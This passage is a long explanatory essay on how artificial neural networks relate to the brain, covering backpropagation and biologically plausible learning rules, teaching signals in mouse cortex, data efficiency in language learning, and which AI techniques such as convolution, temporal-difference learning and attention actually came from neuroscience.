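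Kohitij Kar, DiCarlo and colleagues tested this in 2019. They compared monkeys with AlexNet on 1,320 images and picked out 266 that the monkeys recognised much better than AlexNet did, along with 149 control images that both handled about equally well. They then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' IT and measured how long it took before the object could be identified from the activity as reliably as the monkeys identified it. This took about 115 milliseconds for the control images and 145 for the 266 that were harder for AlexNet.

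IT began responding to both groups of images at almost the same time, so the extra 30 milliseconds did not come from a slower start. AlexNet explained about 44% of the explainable variance in IT activity around 100 milliseconds after an image appeared, but under 20% later, when IT was recognizing the objects in many of the hard images. When images were shown briefly and followed immediately by a scrambled picture, which researchers believe disrupts feedback, recognition also worsened more for the hard images than for the others.

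The simplest explanation is that loops help IT with hard images, but the evidence is indirect because the team did not switch any connections off. Networks with more than 20 layers also predicted the late responses better than AlexNet, although they have no loops either. A layer that feeds its output back into itself five times performs the same calculation as five successive layers with identical weights. A very deep network can therefore approximate what a loop computes, though it needs many more units.

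CORnet, a small network with loops, predicted the late IT responses at least as well as the much deeper networks did. The images that the deeper networks still got wrong also took IT the longest to process. The lack of loops is thus a real difference in mechanism, but engineers can partly make up for it by adding layers. Language models have a different kind of loop, since each token a model writes becomes part of its next input.

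Engineers can also build networks from units that fire spikes, but this does not make the networks learn like brains. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) compares two ways of training them. The first strengthens or weakens each synapse according to the relative timing of the spikes on either side of it, as biologists have observed in real neurons. A network of 6,400 excitatory neurons trained this way identified handwritten digits with 95% accuracy. The second replaces each abrupt spike with a smooth curve during training so that backpropagation can work. Networks trained this way have reached about 86% accuracy on ImageNet, a far harder task with 1,000 categories.

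### Backpropagation, step by step

The standard objections to backpropagation as a theory of the brain are easier to follow with the equations in view. Take a network with one hidden layer. Hidden unit j adds up its weighted inputs and applies f, and output k adds up the weighted activity of the hidden units:

aⱼ = Σᵢ uⱼᵢ xᵢ,  hⱼ = f(aⱼ),  yₖ = Σⱼ vₖⱼ hⱼ

If tₖ is the correct value of output k, its error is eₖ = yₖ − tₖ, and training tries to reduce the total E = ½ Σₖ eₖ². For a weight in the last layer, the slope of E is simple:

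slope for vₖⱼ = eₖ hⱼ

A weight in the first layer affects E only through the hidden unit. A small change in uⱼᵢ changes aⱼ by xᵢ times as much. That changes hⱼ by a further factor of f′(aⱼ), the slope of f, and each output by a further factor of vₖⱼ. Multiplying these factors by the errors and adding up over the outputs gives

slope for uⱼᵢ = (Σₖ eₖ vₖⱼ) × f′(aⱼ) × xᵢ

The term in brackets is the hidden unit's error signal, which measures how the unit's activity contributes to the output errors. Suppose the unit feeds two outputs with weights 2 and −1. The first output is too high by 1 and the second is too low by 0.5. The error signal is then 1 × 2 + (−0.5) × (−1) = 2.5, so the unit should become less active. In a deeper network, each layer's error signals are computed in the same way from those of the layer above.

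The main difficulty for a brain is that the bracket contains vₖⱼ, the strength of the connections leaving the hidden unit. A real synapse carries signals one way, and a neuron has no known way to measure the strength of its synapses onto other cells. Backward connections could deliver the errors, but they would need exactly the same strengths as the forward ones. Francis Crick raised this objection in 1989.

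The network must also finish its forward calculation before it can compute any errors, and keep every xᵢ and aⱼ in memory until those errors arrive. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) considers such a strict separation of acting and learning unlikely in a brain, which has to keep responding to the world while it learns. The errors must reach the right cells with the right sign and size, without being mistaken for ordinary signals. The derivative f′ also has no obvious counterpart in a neuron that either fires or does not.

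### Learning rules that a brain might use

The objection about identical weights has turned out to be the easiest to answer. In feedback alignment, errors travel back through fixed random weights, and the forward weights adapt to them. Suppose an output is too low, the random backward weight is positive and the forward weight is negative. The feedback makes the hidden unit more active, which at first lowers the output further. But the last layer's learning rule raises the weights of active units whenever the output is too low. The forward weight therefore rises until it is also positive, and the feedback then pushes the hidden unit in the right direction.

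Feedback alignment works on small tasks but poorly on large ones. Al Mubasher and Awad cite a test on ImageNet in which it reached about a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, tested a variant that sends the output error straight to each part of a network, and it failed almost completely on a small vision transformer. Their improved version replaces the random weights with small helper networks that learn to imitate the layers between a given point and the output.

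Other methods let the backward weights learn to match the forward ones. In Kolen–Pollack learning, both sets receive the same changes and both slowly shrink. If a forward weight starts at 2 and the corresponding backward weight at −1, they differ by 3. The shared changes add equally to both weights, so they don't affect the difference. Shrinking both weights by 10% per step reduces the difference to 2.7, then 2.43, and to under 0.3 after 22 steps.

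| Learning rule | Network | ImageNet accuracy | Backpropagation, same network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct feedback alignment | ResNet-32 | 44.2% | 69.2% |
| Direct feedback alignment | Small vision transformer | 0.7% | 73.6% |
| Lin and colleagues' version | ResNet-32 | 61.3% | 69.2% |
| Lin and colleagues' version | Small vision transformer | 66.3% | 73.6% |
| Kolen–Pollack | ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 77.1% |
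| Weight Mirror | ResNet-50 | 76.6% | 77.1% |

Kolen–Pollack and Weight Mirror come so close to backpropagation that the need for identical weights is no longer a strong argument against something similar in the brain. But both methods still use separate phases. The results of Lin and colleagues depend partly on backpropagation, because they divided each network into three blocks and used backpropagation within each block. Their helper networks have two layers, so training them also requires backpropagation.

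In 2020 Timothy Lillicrap, Geoffrey Hinton and three colleagues proposed an answer to several of the remaining objections. They suggested that feedback connections nudge neurons towards activity that would produce a better output, and that synapses learn from the resulting change in activity. A brain could then represent errors as changes in ordinary activity. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* describes a simulated circuit based on this proposal that learns continuously instead of alternating between phases.

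In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) propose that brains may do something better than approximate backpropagation. In this process, which they call prospective configuration, neurons first settle into the activity they should have had, and the synapses then change to make that activity more likely. Predictive coding networks, in which each layer predicts the activity of another, do this naturally.

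In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because its ear is injured. A minimal version has one input fixed at 1, one hidden neuron and two outputs, with every weight equal to 1. Backpropagation corrects for the missing sound partly by weakening the connection from the river to the hidden neuron, which also weakens the correct expectation of salmon.

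Under prospective configuration, the input and the smell pull the hidden neuron's activity h towards 1, while the silence pulls it towards 0. The activity settles at h = 2/3, where the sum of the squared mismatches is smallest. At that level the hidden neuron predicts too weak a salmon smell, so its connection to the smell neuron becomes stronger and offsets most of the drop in expected smell. With a learning rate of 0.3, one step lowers the expected sound to 0.78 but the expected smell only to 0.96. Backpropagation tuned to produce the same drop in sound would lower the expected smell to 0.88.

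Song and colleagues found that this rule beat backpropagation when networks had to learn from one example at a time, switch between tasks, cope with changing labels or learn from little data, all conditions that animals face. It also did better on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and on three simple reinforcement learning tasks. But the tasks are tiny by the standards of current AI, and letting the activity settle before every weight change takes a lot of computation on ordinary computers.

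Some behavioural evidence also supports prospective configuration. In an earlier experiment, people learned to push against a force in one direction when the screen was blue and in the opposite direction when it was red. When the "blue" force later appeared on a red screen, people also adjusted what they did on blue screens. A small network using prospective configuration reproduced this, because the force reactivated the hidden neuron for the blue context, but a small network trained by backpropagation did not. Backpropagation in a simple network therefore cannot explain the behaviour, though it might in a more elaborate one.

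Brains also have to work out which earlier events led to a result. Backpropagation does this by storing a network's whole recent history and working backwards through it. E-prop instead gives each synapse a fading trace of its own recent activity, and a later error signal uses that trace to change the synapse's strength. According to Al Mubasher and Awad, e-prop came close to backpropagation on speech sounds and two Atari games, but nobody has used it to train a recurrent network that matches transformers on language.

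Scaling remains the main problem for alternatives to backpropagation. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) reports training predictive coding networks of more than 100 layers, but only on simple tasks. Al Mubasher and Awad found no rule that avoids all of backpropagation's biologically implausible steps and also works at the largest scales. These limits are a good reason for engineers training large models today to keep using backpropagation, but they are weak evidence about brains, partly because AI chips are designed for the large matrix multiplications that backpropagation needs and most alternatives run poorly on them.

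### Teaching signals in mouse cortex

Computer experiments can show only that a brain could learn in a certain way. To find out whether it does, researchers have to look in the brain for the signals that guide learning. Every neuron may receive the same signal, such as a burst of dopamine after a reward, but a shared signal does not indicate which neurons contributed to the success. Backpropagation and most of its rivals instead give each neuron its own signal.

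Neuroscientists could not easily test whether neurons receive individual instructions because they rarely know what a given neuron contributes to behaviour. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by choosing each neuron's contribution themselves. They connected eight to ten neurons in a mouse's cortex to a striped pattern on a screen, so that activity in half of them turned the pattern towards a target angle and activity in the other half turned it away. The mouse received a reward when the pattern reached the target. All six mice learned the task.

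The researchers compared activity near each neuron's cell body with activity far out along its dendrites, where feedback from other brain areas tends to arrive. When the mouse was getting closer to the target, the outer dendrites of the helpful neurons were more active than expected from their cell bodies' activity, and those of the unhelpful neurons were less active. The pattern reversed when the mouse was moving away from the target. The team then used optogenetics to activate cells that inhibit these dendrites, which eliminated the neuron-specific signals and disrupted learning.

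*Nature* published the study in February 2026. Mark Harnett, who led it, told MIT that it was the first biological evidence of such neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex. The study also weakens the objection about separate phases, because a neuron that receives feedback in its outer dendrites and ordinary input near its cell body can keep the two signals separate even when they arrive at the same time. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* describes a simulated network that uses this arrangement to train several layers.

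The experiment does not show that mice use backpropagation. The dendritic signals reflected whether the error was growing or shrinking, while backpropagation uses the error itself. Prospective configuration, like backpropagation, gives each neuron its own signal, so the result does not favour either theory. The effects were also modest. A classifier using the dendritic signals predicted whether a trial was about to succeed with 57% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance.

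The chosen neurons also controlled the screen directly, so the task did not test the hardest part of the problem, which is determining how much units many layers from the output contributed to an error. Backpropagation is valuable because it can do this. Neurons outside the interface whose activity resembled that of one of the two groups showed the same dendritic pattern, which hints that the signals may not be limited to neurons that control the output directly. Francioni and colleagues do not yet know where the signals come from, or how much they change synapses rather than guide the mouse's behaviour at that moment.

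### Is the brain's learning rule worse?

Researchers who looked for backpropagation in the brain often assumed that the brain's method must be at least as good. Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 paper that made backpropagation popular, had long expected AI to improve as it became more like the brain. But in 2023 he said he suspected that backpropagation was a better learning algorithm than the brain's, because large language models held far more knowledge than any one person in far fewer connections.

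That is good evidence that backpropagation packs knowledge efficiently into weights, but brains have little experience relative to their number of connections. Eighty years is about 2.5 billion seconds, so a brain with 600 trillion synapses has about 240,000 of them for every second of its life. A model with a trillion weights that trains on two trillion tokens has two tokens for every weight. A learning rule that suits one situation may work poorly in the other, and Song and colleagues' results with few examples are consistent with this. Hinton's argument therefore gives engineers a reason not to copy the brain's learning rule where data are plentiful, but it is much less persuasive for a robot that has to learn from a handful of attempts.

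### How much experience, and how much is built in

The difference in experience is clearest in language. A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard 73 million by age ten. Many current large language models train on more than two trillion tokens. At about three words for every four tokens, two trillion tokens is 1.5 trillion words, or about 20,000 times what the child has heard.

The gap is less obvious in vision. At three eye movements a second, a child takes roughly 130,000 glances in a twelve-hour day, so the 1.2 million photographs used to train many vision networks correspond to about nine days of looking. But the photographs are labelled and more varied than a child's glances, which are mostly at the same few rooms. Training also usually repeats each photograph many times. In his exchange with Bowers, Andrew Lampinen conceded that the objection about data has some force for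 language models but found it much less clear for vision.

One explanation for children's efficiency is that they start with more built in. In 2019 Anthony Zador argued that animals owe most of their abilities to innate wiring rather than clever learning rules. He suggested that the genome's small size may even help, because it has room only for compact wiring rules and not for details too specific to be useful to the next generation.

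Language models are a test of how much innate knowledge a learner needs to acquire language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Innateness and Language*, the central idea in this debate is that the models have no language-specific knowledge or biases before training and behave like competent speakers afterwards. This undermines the claim that nobody could learn grammar from examples without innate knowledge of it, but it is weak evidence about children until the models can learn from about as many examples as a child gets.

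Researchers have therefore trained networks on much less data, such as the limited text allowed in the BabyLM challenge, a competition for language models, or video from a camera on a single child's head. In *The successes and failures of Artificial Neural Networks*, Bowers (2025) acknowledges that networks can master syntax from about as much language as a child experiences in a few years, and can learn from the head-camera video which words go with which objects. But he argues that the networks' training and resources were too unlike a child's to support conclusions about innate knowledge.

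He complains that networks go through the same data many times, whereas "children only live once". Twenty passes through ten million words amount to 200 million words of practice. He is right to count the repeats, though children may also replay experiences in memory. Text and speech also differ in kind. Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2025), in *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning*, emphasise that children learn by interacting with people. If children learn more when a parent answers their question than when they overhear the same words, part of their efficiency comes from better data.

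Bowers also lists three signs that networks lack human inductive biases. Unlike networks, children who hear only broken language create a well-structured one. People learn languages more easily when young, but networks showed this pattern better after researchers built in an "innate" bias. Finally, he argues that networks learn real languages about as easily as impossible ones, which have rules that no human language uses, such as forming a question by reversing all the words in a sentence.

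Other researchers dispute the last claim. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* that language models, like infants, learn real languages more easily than impossible ones. Bowers and Mitchell reply in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* that models often learn both equally well, and that the impossible languages they struggle with are just more complex or random. To settle this, researchers would need to compare languages of equal complexity that differ only in whether people could naturally learn them.

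If networks do lack the right biases, engineers could supply them through training rather than by hand. Karpathy applies this idea when he treats pretraining as a stand-in for evolution. A pretrained model can learn a new task from a few examples, much as an animal builds on abilities it was born with. On this view, it is unfair to compare a model's entire training with one childhood, because evolution also shaped the child's brain. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers have not agreed on whether to count those hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

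Bowers told Lampinen that he does not consider pretraining with backpropagation a reasonable proxy for evolution. Pretraining can pass on far more information than genes do. A trillion weights stored at eight bits each hold 8 trillion bits, over 1,300 times the human genome's six billion, so a model can inherit millions of particular facts and phrases. Pretraining on English also teaches the model the language itself, which a child has to learn because it isn't inherited genetically.

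A fairer imitation of evolution would give a network useful biases without teaching it the language in advance. McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried something close to this by first training a network on many artificial languages. They generated these languages from chosen assumptions about what languages are like, so that the network's starting weights would reflect those assumptions. The network could then learn a new language from few examples. This shows that a standard network can acquire strong inductive biases through training, without having them built into its architecture, but it does not show that evolution gave children the same biases.

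## Which AI techniques came from neuroscience

AI could owe a great deal to neuroscience even though its networks work differently from brains. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025), a review of the two fields, calls the influence of neuroscience on AI undeniable. Zador and colleagues relied on the same history when they asked for more funding for NeuroAI. But Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, concludes that the brain inspired AI researchers only loosely and that ideas mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience. One way to judge is to compare, for each technique, what biologists knew, what its inventors said they used, and what made it work.

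### Logical neurons and the perceptron

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, based their model of the neuron on physiology. Biologists knew that a neuron fires completely or not at all, that it fires only when its input passes a threshold, that a signal takes more than half a millisecond to cross a synapse, and that some synapses prevent firing. McCulloch and Pitts turned these facts into simplified neurons that act in discrete steps, and proved that networks of them can carry out a large class of logical expressions.

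McCulloch and Pitts used the example of an illusion in which a cold object feels warm if it touches the skin for a moment, but cold if the contact lasts longer. They showed how to wire a network that reproduces this illusion with two rules. The neuron for cold fires if the cold receptor fired in both of the last two time steps, and the neuron for heat fires if the cold receptor fired three steps ago but not two steps ago. A touch that lasts one step therefore triggers only the sensation of heat.

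They also assumed that the wiring never changes, although they knew that learning changes it. They argued that a fixed network could reproduce the behaviour of a changing one, but neither considered this "a factual explanation" of learning. Their contribution to AI is clear but limited to the threshold unit and the proof that such simple units can compute a great deal together.

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt added learning. In *The Perceptron* (1958), he objected that the logical networks needed exact wiring, whereas the wiring of real brains differs from one animal to the next. He drew on the psychologist Donald Hebb, the economist Friedrich Hayek and others in assuming that the most important connections are largely random at birth and that experience then changes them. He had little else to draw on, because theories of how the brain stores memories were still mostly speculation. His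 perceptron had a "retina" of light-sensitive points, association units connected to random sets of those points, and response units that gave the answer.

In a later version, a wrong answer changed the weights of the active units. Suppose two association units are active, with weights of 0.2 and −0.5, and the response unit fires only if their total is above zero. It should fire, but the total is −0.3, so it doesn't. Adding 0.2 to each weight raises the total to 0.1, and the unit fires. Mathematicians proved that if any set of these weights can solve a task, repeated corrections will find a set that does. The proof doesn't depend on whether neurons learn this way.

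Rosenblatt (1962), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, called the perceptron "first and foremost a brain model" and said that inventing AI devices was not his main concern. He blamed the press for inflated claims about it, citing a headline about a Frankenstein monster designed by the Navy. *The New York Times* had run the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. But Rosenblatt (1958) had contributed to the excitement by announcing in his laboratory's newsletter that a machine would soon be able to recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". The machine the laboratory demonstrated in 1960 could identify letters only after people had trained it.

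### From the visual cortex to reading cheques

Convolutional networks have stronger roots in biology. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from neurons in the visual cortex of cats. They distinguished simple cells, which respond to an edge at a particular place and angle, from complex cells, which keep responding when the edge moves a little. They proposed that complex cells combine signals from simple cells, and that a similar arrangement recurs at higher stages of visual processing.

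In *Neocognitron* (1980), Kunihiko Fukushima built Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy into a network. Its "S-cells" detect features, and each "C-cell" responds if any of several neighbouring S-cells has found its feature. Fukushima hoped that a network that recognised patterns as people do would provide a clue to how the brain does it. He admitted that the hierarchy was not correct in its original form, because some complex cells also receive signals that bypass the simple cells, but he kept it as a description of the main flow of information.

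All the S-cells that detect one feature have identical connections, shifted to different places in the image. During training, the most active cell in a group adjusted its connections and the others copied the change. Fukushima wrote that nobody knew whether real synapses did anything similar. He drew some support from fish and amphibians. If half of their tectum, a visual brain area, is missing, nerve fibres from the whole retina regrow into an orderly, compressed map on the remaining half. This regrowth does not show that the visual cortex has shared connections, but Fukushima later said it had inspired the method, according to Asian Scientist's *The Maverick Who Gave Machines The Gift Of Sight*.

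*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) defends a similar design on engineering grounds, arguing that a network with fewer adjustable numbers is more likely to generalise to new images. In one part of the network's first layer, 576 units each took input from a patch of five by five pixels. Because these units shared the same 25 weights and bias, they needed only 26 adjustable numbers instead of 14,976 (576 × 26). The complete network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 adjustable numbers. After three days of training, mostly on digits from handwritten zip codes, it misread 3.4% of the test digits.

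In 1989, Le Cun and colleagues compared their design to Fukushima's Neocognitron but did not cite Hubel and Wiesel. They emphasised that they had used backpropagation, whereas the Neocognitron learned without labels. In *Convolutional Networks and Applications in Vision*, LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet (2010) described the idea as rooted in Hubel and Wiesel's work and listed the simpler architecture and backpropagation as the innovations of 1989. By the late 1990s, a system built on such networks was reading over 10% of all cheques in the United States.

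Gershman points out that Hubel and Wiesel's data contradict weight sharing. The simple cells they recorded varied in shape, and the regions they responded to ranged from 4 to 10 degrees of the visual field, whereas units that share weights are exact copies. This biologically wrong assumption was very useful in practice because it left far fewer weights to learn. Neuroscience supplied the plan of alternating feature detection and pooling, which reached LeCun through Fukushima. But weight sharing works because a shape looks much the same wherever it appears in an image, and engineers can know that without studying a brain.

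### Prediction errors and dopamine

Temporal-difference learning came from psychology and computer science before neuroscientists found anything like it in the brain. In the 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin taught rats that one cue predicted an outcome and then added a second cue. The rats learned little about the second cue, which suggested that animals learn only when an outcome surprises them. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner expressed this idea as an equation in 1972. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended it from whole trials to successive moments (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026, *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*).

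The method compares each prediction with the next one, so the learner does not have to wait for the final outcome:

δ = r + γV′ − V

new V = V + αδ

Here V is the current prediction of future reward, r is the reward received, and V′ is the prediction one step later. The discount γ makes distant rewards count for less, α sets the speed of learning, and δ is the prediction error. Suppose a light comes on one step before a drop of juice worth 1, and a monkey that sees the light predicts a reward of 0.6. When the juice arrives, the monkey expects no more, so with γ = 0.9 the error is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.6 = 0.4. If α is 0.25, the prediction rises to 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. The next time, the error is 0.3, and it keeps shrinking until the monkey fully expects the juice.

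*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared the method with recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons. The table gives the error in four situations, with the same discount as before and a prediction of 1 after learning.

| Situation | r | γV′ | V | δ | Recorded dopamine activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives before any learning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Burst |
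| Light comes on after learning | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | Burst |
| Expected juice arrives | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No change |
| Expected juice fails to arrive | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Drop below the usual rate |

Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons behaved this way. The drop came when the juice was due, more than a second after the light came on, and no other cue signaled that time, so the brain must have kept track of when to expect the reward.

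Dopamine cannot have guided the invention of temporal-difference learning, because researchers only later discovered that dopamine activity matched the algorithm. Schultz and colleagues write that data on animal behaviour originally inspired it, but Gershman considers even that inspiration weak. Sutton and Barto published papers on conditioning in 1981 and 1990 that drew on largely the same experiments, but only the later one used temporal-difference learning. Gershman argues that their understanding of the problem any learner has to solve had changed in between. This is good evidence that the data did not suggest the algorithm directly. But Sutton and Barto were also trying to explain animal learning, so psychology helped them choose the problem.

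Later experiments strengthened the link to dopamine but also showed its limits. When researchers used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons during an experiment like Kamin's, the rats did learn about the second cue. But Dudhabhate and Costa report that dopamine neurons differ depending on where they send signals, and many do not seem to carry prediction errors. Dopamine release also rises as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which the simplest version of the theory does not predict.

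Experiments on mice described in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* challenge the assumption that more pairings of cue and reward in a fixed time produce more learning. The mice learned more from each reward when rewards were further apart, so doubling the number of pairings in an hour would teach them no more overall. Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024), in *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations*, cite other conflicts between experiments and the standard account of dopamine, and propose a different model. Neuroscientists may yet replace the standard account, but temporal-difference learning would still work for engineers, who have used it to train programs to play backgammon at master level.

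### Replay, dropout, pruning and attention

Other techniques have a weaker or disputed connection to the brain. In experience replay, a system stores its past experiences and trains on random samples of them. Long-Ji Lin introduced the method to reinforcement learning in the early 1990s because using each experience once and then discarding it was wasteful. DeepMind's Atari-playing network of 2015 kept the last million frames and drew 32 experiences at a time. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, and random sampling keeps the network from training on long runs of similar examples.

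The DeepMind team called this mechanism biologically inspired. The hippocampus, a brain area essential for memory, reactivates patterns from recent experience during sleep. The best-known evidence of this reactivation, from Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton, appeared in 1994, two years after Lin's main paper. The hippocampus also often replays events in order, while DeepMind's network benefited from breaking up their order. Neuroscience may have encouraged DeepMind to use replay, but it probably did not give Lin the idea.

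Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step, so that no unit can depend on particular partners. Hassabis and colleagues trace it to the randomness with which neurons fire. In their 2014 paper, the inventors give a different motivation, the theory that sexual reproduction favours genes that work well with many different partners. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors, has also credited his bank's practice of moving tellers around, which he guessed made it harder for them to conspire in a fraud. Whatever its origin, engineers adopted dropout because it made networks generalise better in experiments.

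Pruning removes a network's least important weights. *Bridging Brains and Machines* repeats the common account that it imitates the way a child's brain removes weak synapses. Le Cun and colleagues used an early version, called Optimal Brain Damage, to reduce the adjustable numbers in their digit-recognition network to a quarter. Despite its name, this method uses calculus to choose which weights to remove. It estimates how much the error would rise without a given weight by multiplying half the weight's square by the curvature of the error. A weight of 2 with a curvature of 0.1 scores 0.2, while a weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 8 scores 1, so the method would remove the stronger connection first.

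The attention in a transformer shares little more than a name with attention in the brain. Psychologists use the word for selecting some information at the expense of the rest, usually because a person cannot process everything at once. A transformer instead scores every available token. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced this type of attention in 2014 to improve translation software, which until then had compressed each sentence into a single fixed-length list of numbers. Bahdanau's own experience of translating contributed to the idea, but brain research did not. In an email that Andrej Karpathy later published, Bahdanau recalled being inspired by translation exercises at school, in which his gaze moved back and forth between two texts. Bengio suggested the name "attention" only when the paper was nearly finished.

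*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer with arguments about computation that don't depend on how brains work. Earlier language networks processed words in sequence, which made it hard to spread the work across many processors. They also had to pass information through 50 steps to connect words 50 positions apart, whereas attention connects them in one.

### Programmes that followed the brain closely

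If the brain were a reliable guide, the projects that followed it most closely should have done especially well. Jeff Hawkins started Numenta in 2005 to base AI on a theory of the cortex. Its main method, hierarchical temporal memory, arranges units in columns and keeps only about 2% of the columns active at a time. Different units within a column respond to the same input in different contexts. After learning the sequences ABCD and XBCY, the network represents C differently in each, so it can predict D after ABC and Y after XBC.

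In 2016 Numenta's researchers reported that the method predicted demand for New York taxis about as well as the leading sequence networks of the time, and adapted faster when the researchers changed the pattern of demand. Its ability to learn continuously from a stream of data is a strength, but the method did not spread to large-scale vision or language, and Numenta later worked on making conventional deep networks run faster.

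Hinton's capsule networks borrowed less from biology. He thought pooling throws away information about how the parts of an object fit together, and he compared capsules to small columns of neurons in the cortex. A capsule is a group of units whose combined output represents whether something is present and properties such as its position and angle. Each capsule for a part predicts the position and angle of the whole. If the capsules for a nose and a mouth predict the same position and angle for a face, the capsule for that face becomes active.

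In 2017 Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton found that capsules separated overlapping digits with an error rate of 5.2%, compared with 8.1% for a convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the capsules' error rate was 10.6%, roughly what convolutional networks had achieved when researchers first tried them on it. Google engineers Paul Barham and Michael Isard later argued that existing chips and software ran capsules inefficiently. Capsules may therefore not have had a fair test, but they have not displaced conventional networks.

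The neuroscientist Henry Markram tried to copy the brain much more literally. His Blue Brain Project, which began at EPFL in 2005, published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses in a rat's cortex in 2015. In 2013 he became a leader of the European Union's Human Brain Project, which set out to simulate the whole human brain within a decade. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in 2014 criticising its direction and management, and the project then shifted towards shared tools. It ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It had not simulated a human brain, but it had produced detailed brain atlases, a research platform and two brain-inspired computers.

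Neither project produced a technique that prominent AI systems use. This is weak evidence against brain-inspired AI, because both were mainly neuroscience projects and neither reached the scale of a whole brain. It is stronger evidence that assembling biological detail does not by itself reveal which details matter for intelligence.

Engineers have had clearer success using ideas from the nervous system to save energy. Neuromorphic chips imitate some of its features, often with units that communicate through spikes. A spiking unit computes only when a spike arrives. If 20 of its 1,000 inputs are active, it performs 20 additions, while an ordinary unit would multiply and add all 1,000. If 900 are active, most of the saving disappears. These chips also store weights close to where they use them, so they need less energy to move data. IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 ran a million spiking units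 on about 70 milliwatts, less than a hundredth of the power of a small light bulb.

Spikes may not account for most of the energy saving. IBM's later NorthPole chip has no spikes but keeps its memory beside its processors. In 2023, IBM reported that the chip classified images with about 25 times the energy efficiency of a comparable graphics chip. Gershman likewise says it is not yet clear which biological details matter for the performance of spiking chips.

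Intel's Hala Point, a neuromorphic research system from 2024, has 1.15 billion spiking units but is not competitive for training large models. In a 2025 experiment, researchers ran a language model of 370 million parameters on Intel's Loihi 2 chip and used about half the energy that transformers needed on a small graphics chip. The model was tiny by current standards, and the researchers had to use one designed to avoid large matrix multiplications. In 2026, neuromorphic hardware is still used mostly for research and in low-power devices such as sensors, while developers train leading models on graphics chips and similar processors.

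### Would engineers have found these ideas anyway?

Even when a technique clearly came from biology, AI researchers may not have needed biology to find it. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams had already described weight sharing in 1986, as Le Cun and colleagues acknowledge. In the late 1980s, Alexander Waibel and others shared weights across time in a speech network so that it could recognise a sound whenever it occurred. In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel's draughts program at IBM adjusted its assessment of a position towards that of a later one, which is close to temporal-difference learning. Engineers would probably have arrived at both techniques without Hubel and Wiesel's experiments on cats or Kamin's on rats, though perhaps later.

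Accounts of AI successes also tend to leave out techniques that did not come from biology. *Bridging Brains and Machines* attributes the defeat of the best human Go players to two brain-inspired approaches, neural networks and reinforcement learning, strengthening each other. But DeepMind's AlphaGo also relied on tree search, which came from game programming and is one of the general methods Sutton praises in "The Bitter Lesson". To find out how much each technique contributed, researchers have to remove it and measure how much performance drops, whether or not the technique came from biology.

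Gershman has a more general reason for doubting that engineers can derive principles by studying the brain. Recordings do not show which details matter, so researchers need a theory before they look, and neuroscientists have often taken theirs from other fields, including information theory and statistics. He thinks it more realistic to develop an algorithm first and treat any match that neuroscientists later find in the brain as a clue that the algorithm is a good one. Hubel and Wiesel's work is a partial exception. They described a hierarchy specific enough for Fukushima to build, although they had no working program for recognising objects.

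Papers are also an imperfect record of influence. LeCun credited Hubel and Wiesel in 2010, but the 1989 digit paper does not mention their influence. The brain may have influenced AI most by motivating people. Rosenblatt and Rumelhart were psychologists, and Hinton and Sutton took their first degrees in psychology. Neural networks performed poorly for decades, so there was little practical reason to keep working on them. People who wanted to understand minds had another reason, and without them deep learning might have arrived considerably later.

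## When a resemblance to the brain is not what produced the result

Engineers find out what a component contributes by removing it, a test called an ablation. In two recent disputes, researchers credited a resemblance to the brain before anyone had run this test. An AI company attributed a network's success at puzzles to a design modelled on the cortex, and neuroscientists thought a pattern in trained networks explained one in the brain.

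### A fast module and a slow one

In June 2025 the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence published a small network that could solve puzzles that much larger language models failed. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the network's design (HRM), which is based on three features of the brain. Higher areas of the cortex work more slowly and abstractly than lower ones, slow and fast rhythms keep the levels separate, and feedback connections refine the result. The company's founder, Guan Wang, said in a press release on ACN Newswire that it had started from the brain "because nature has already spent billions of years perfecting it".

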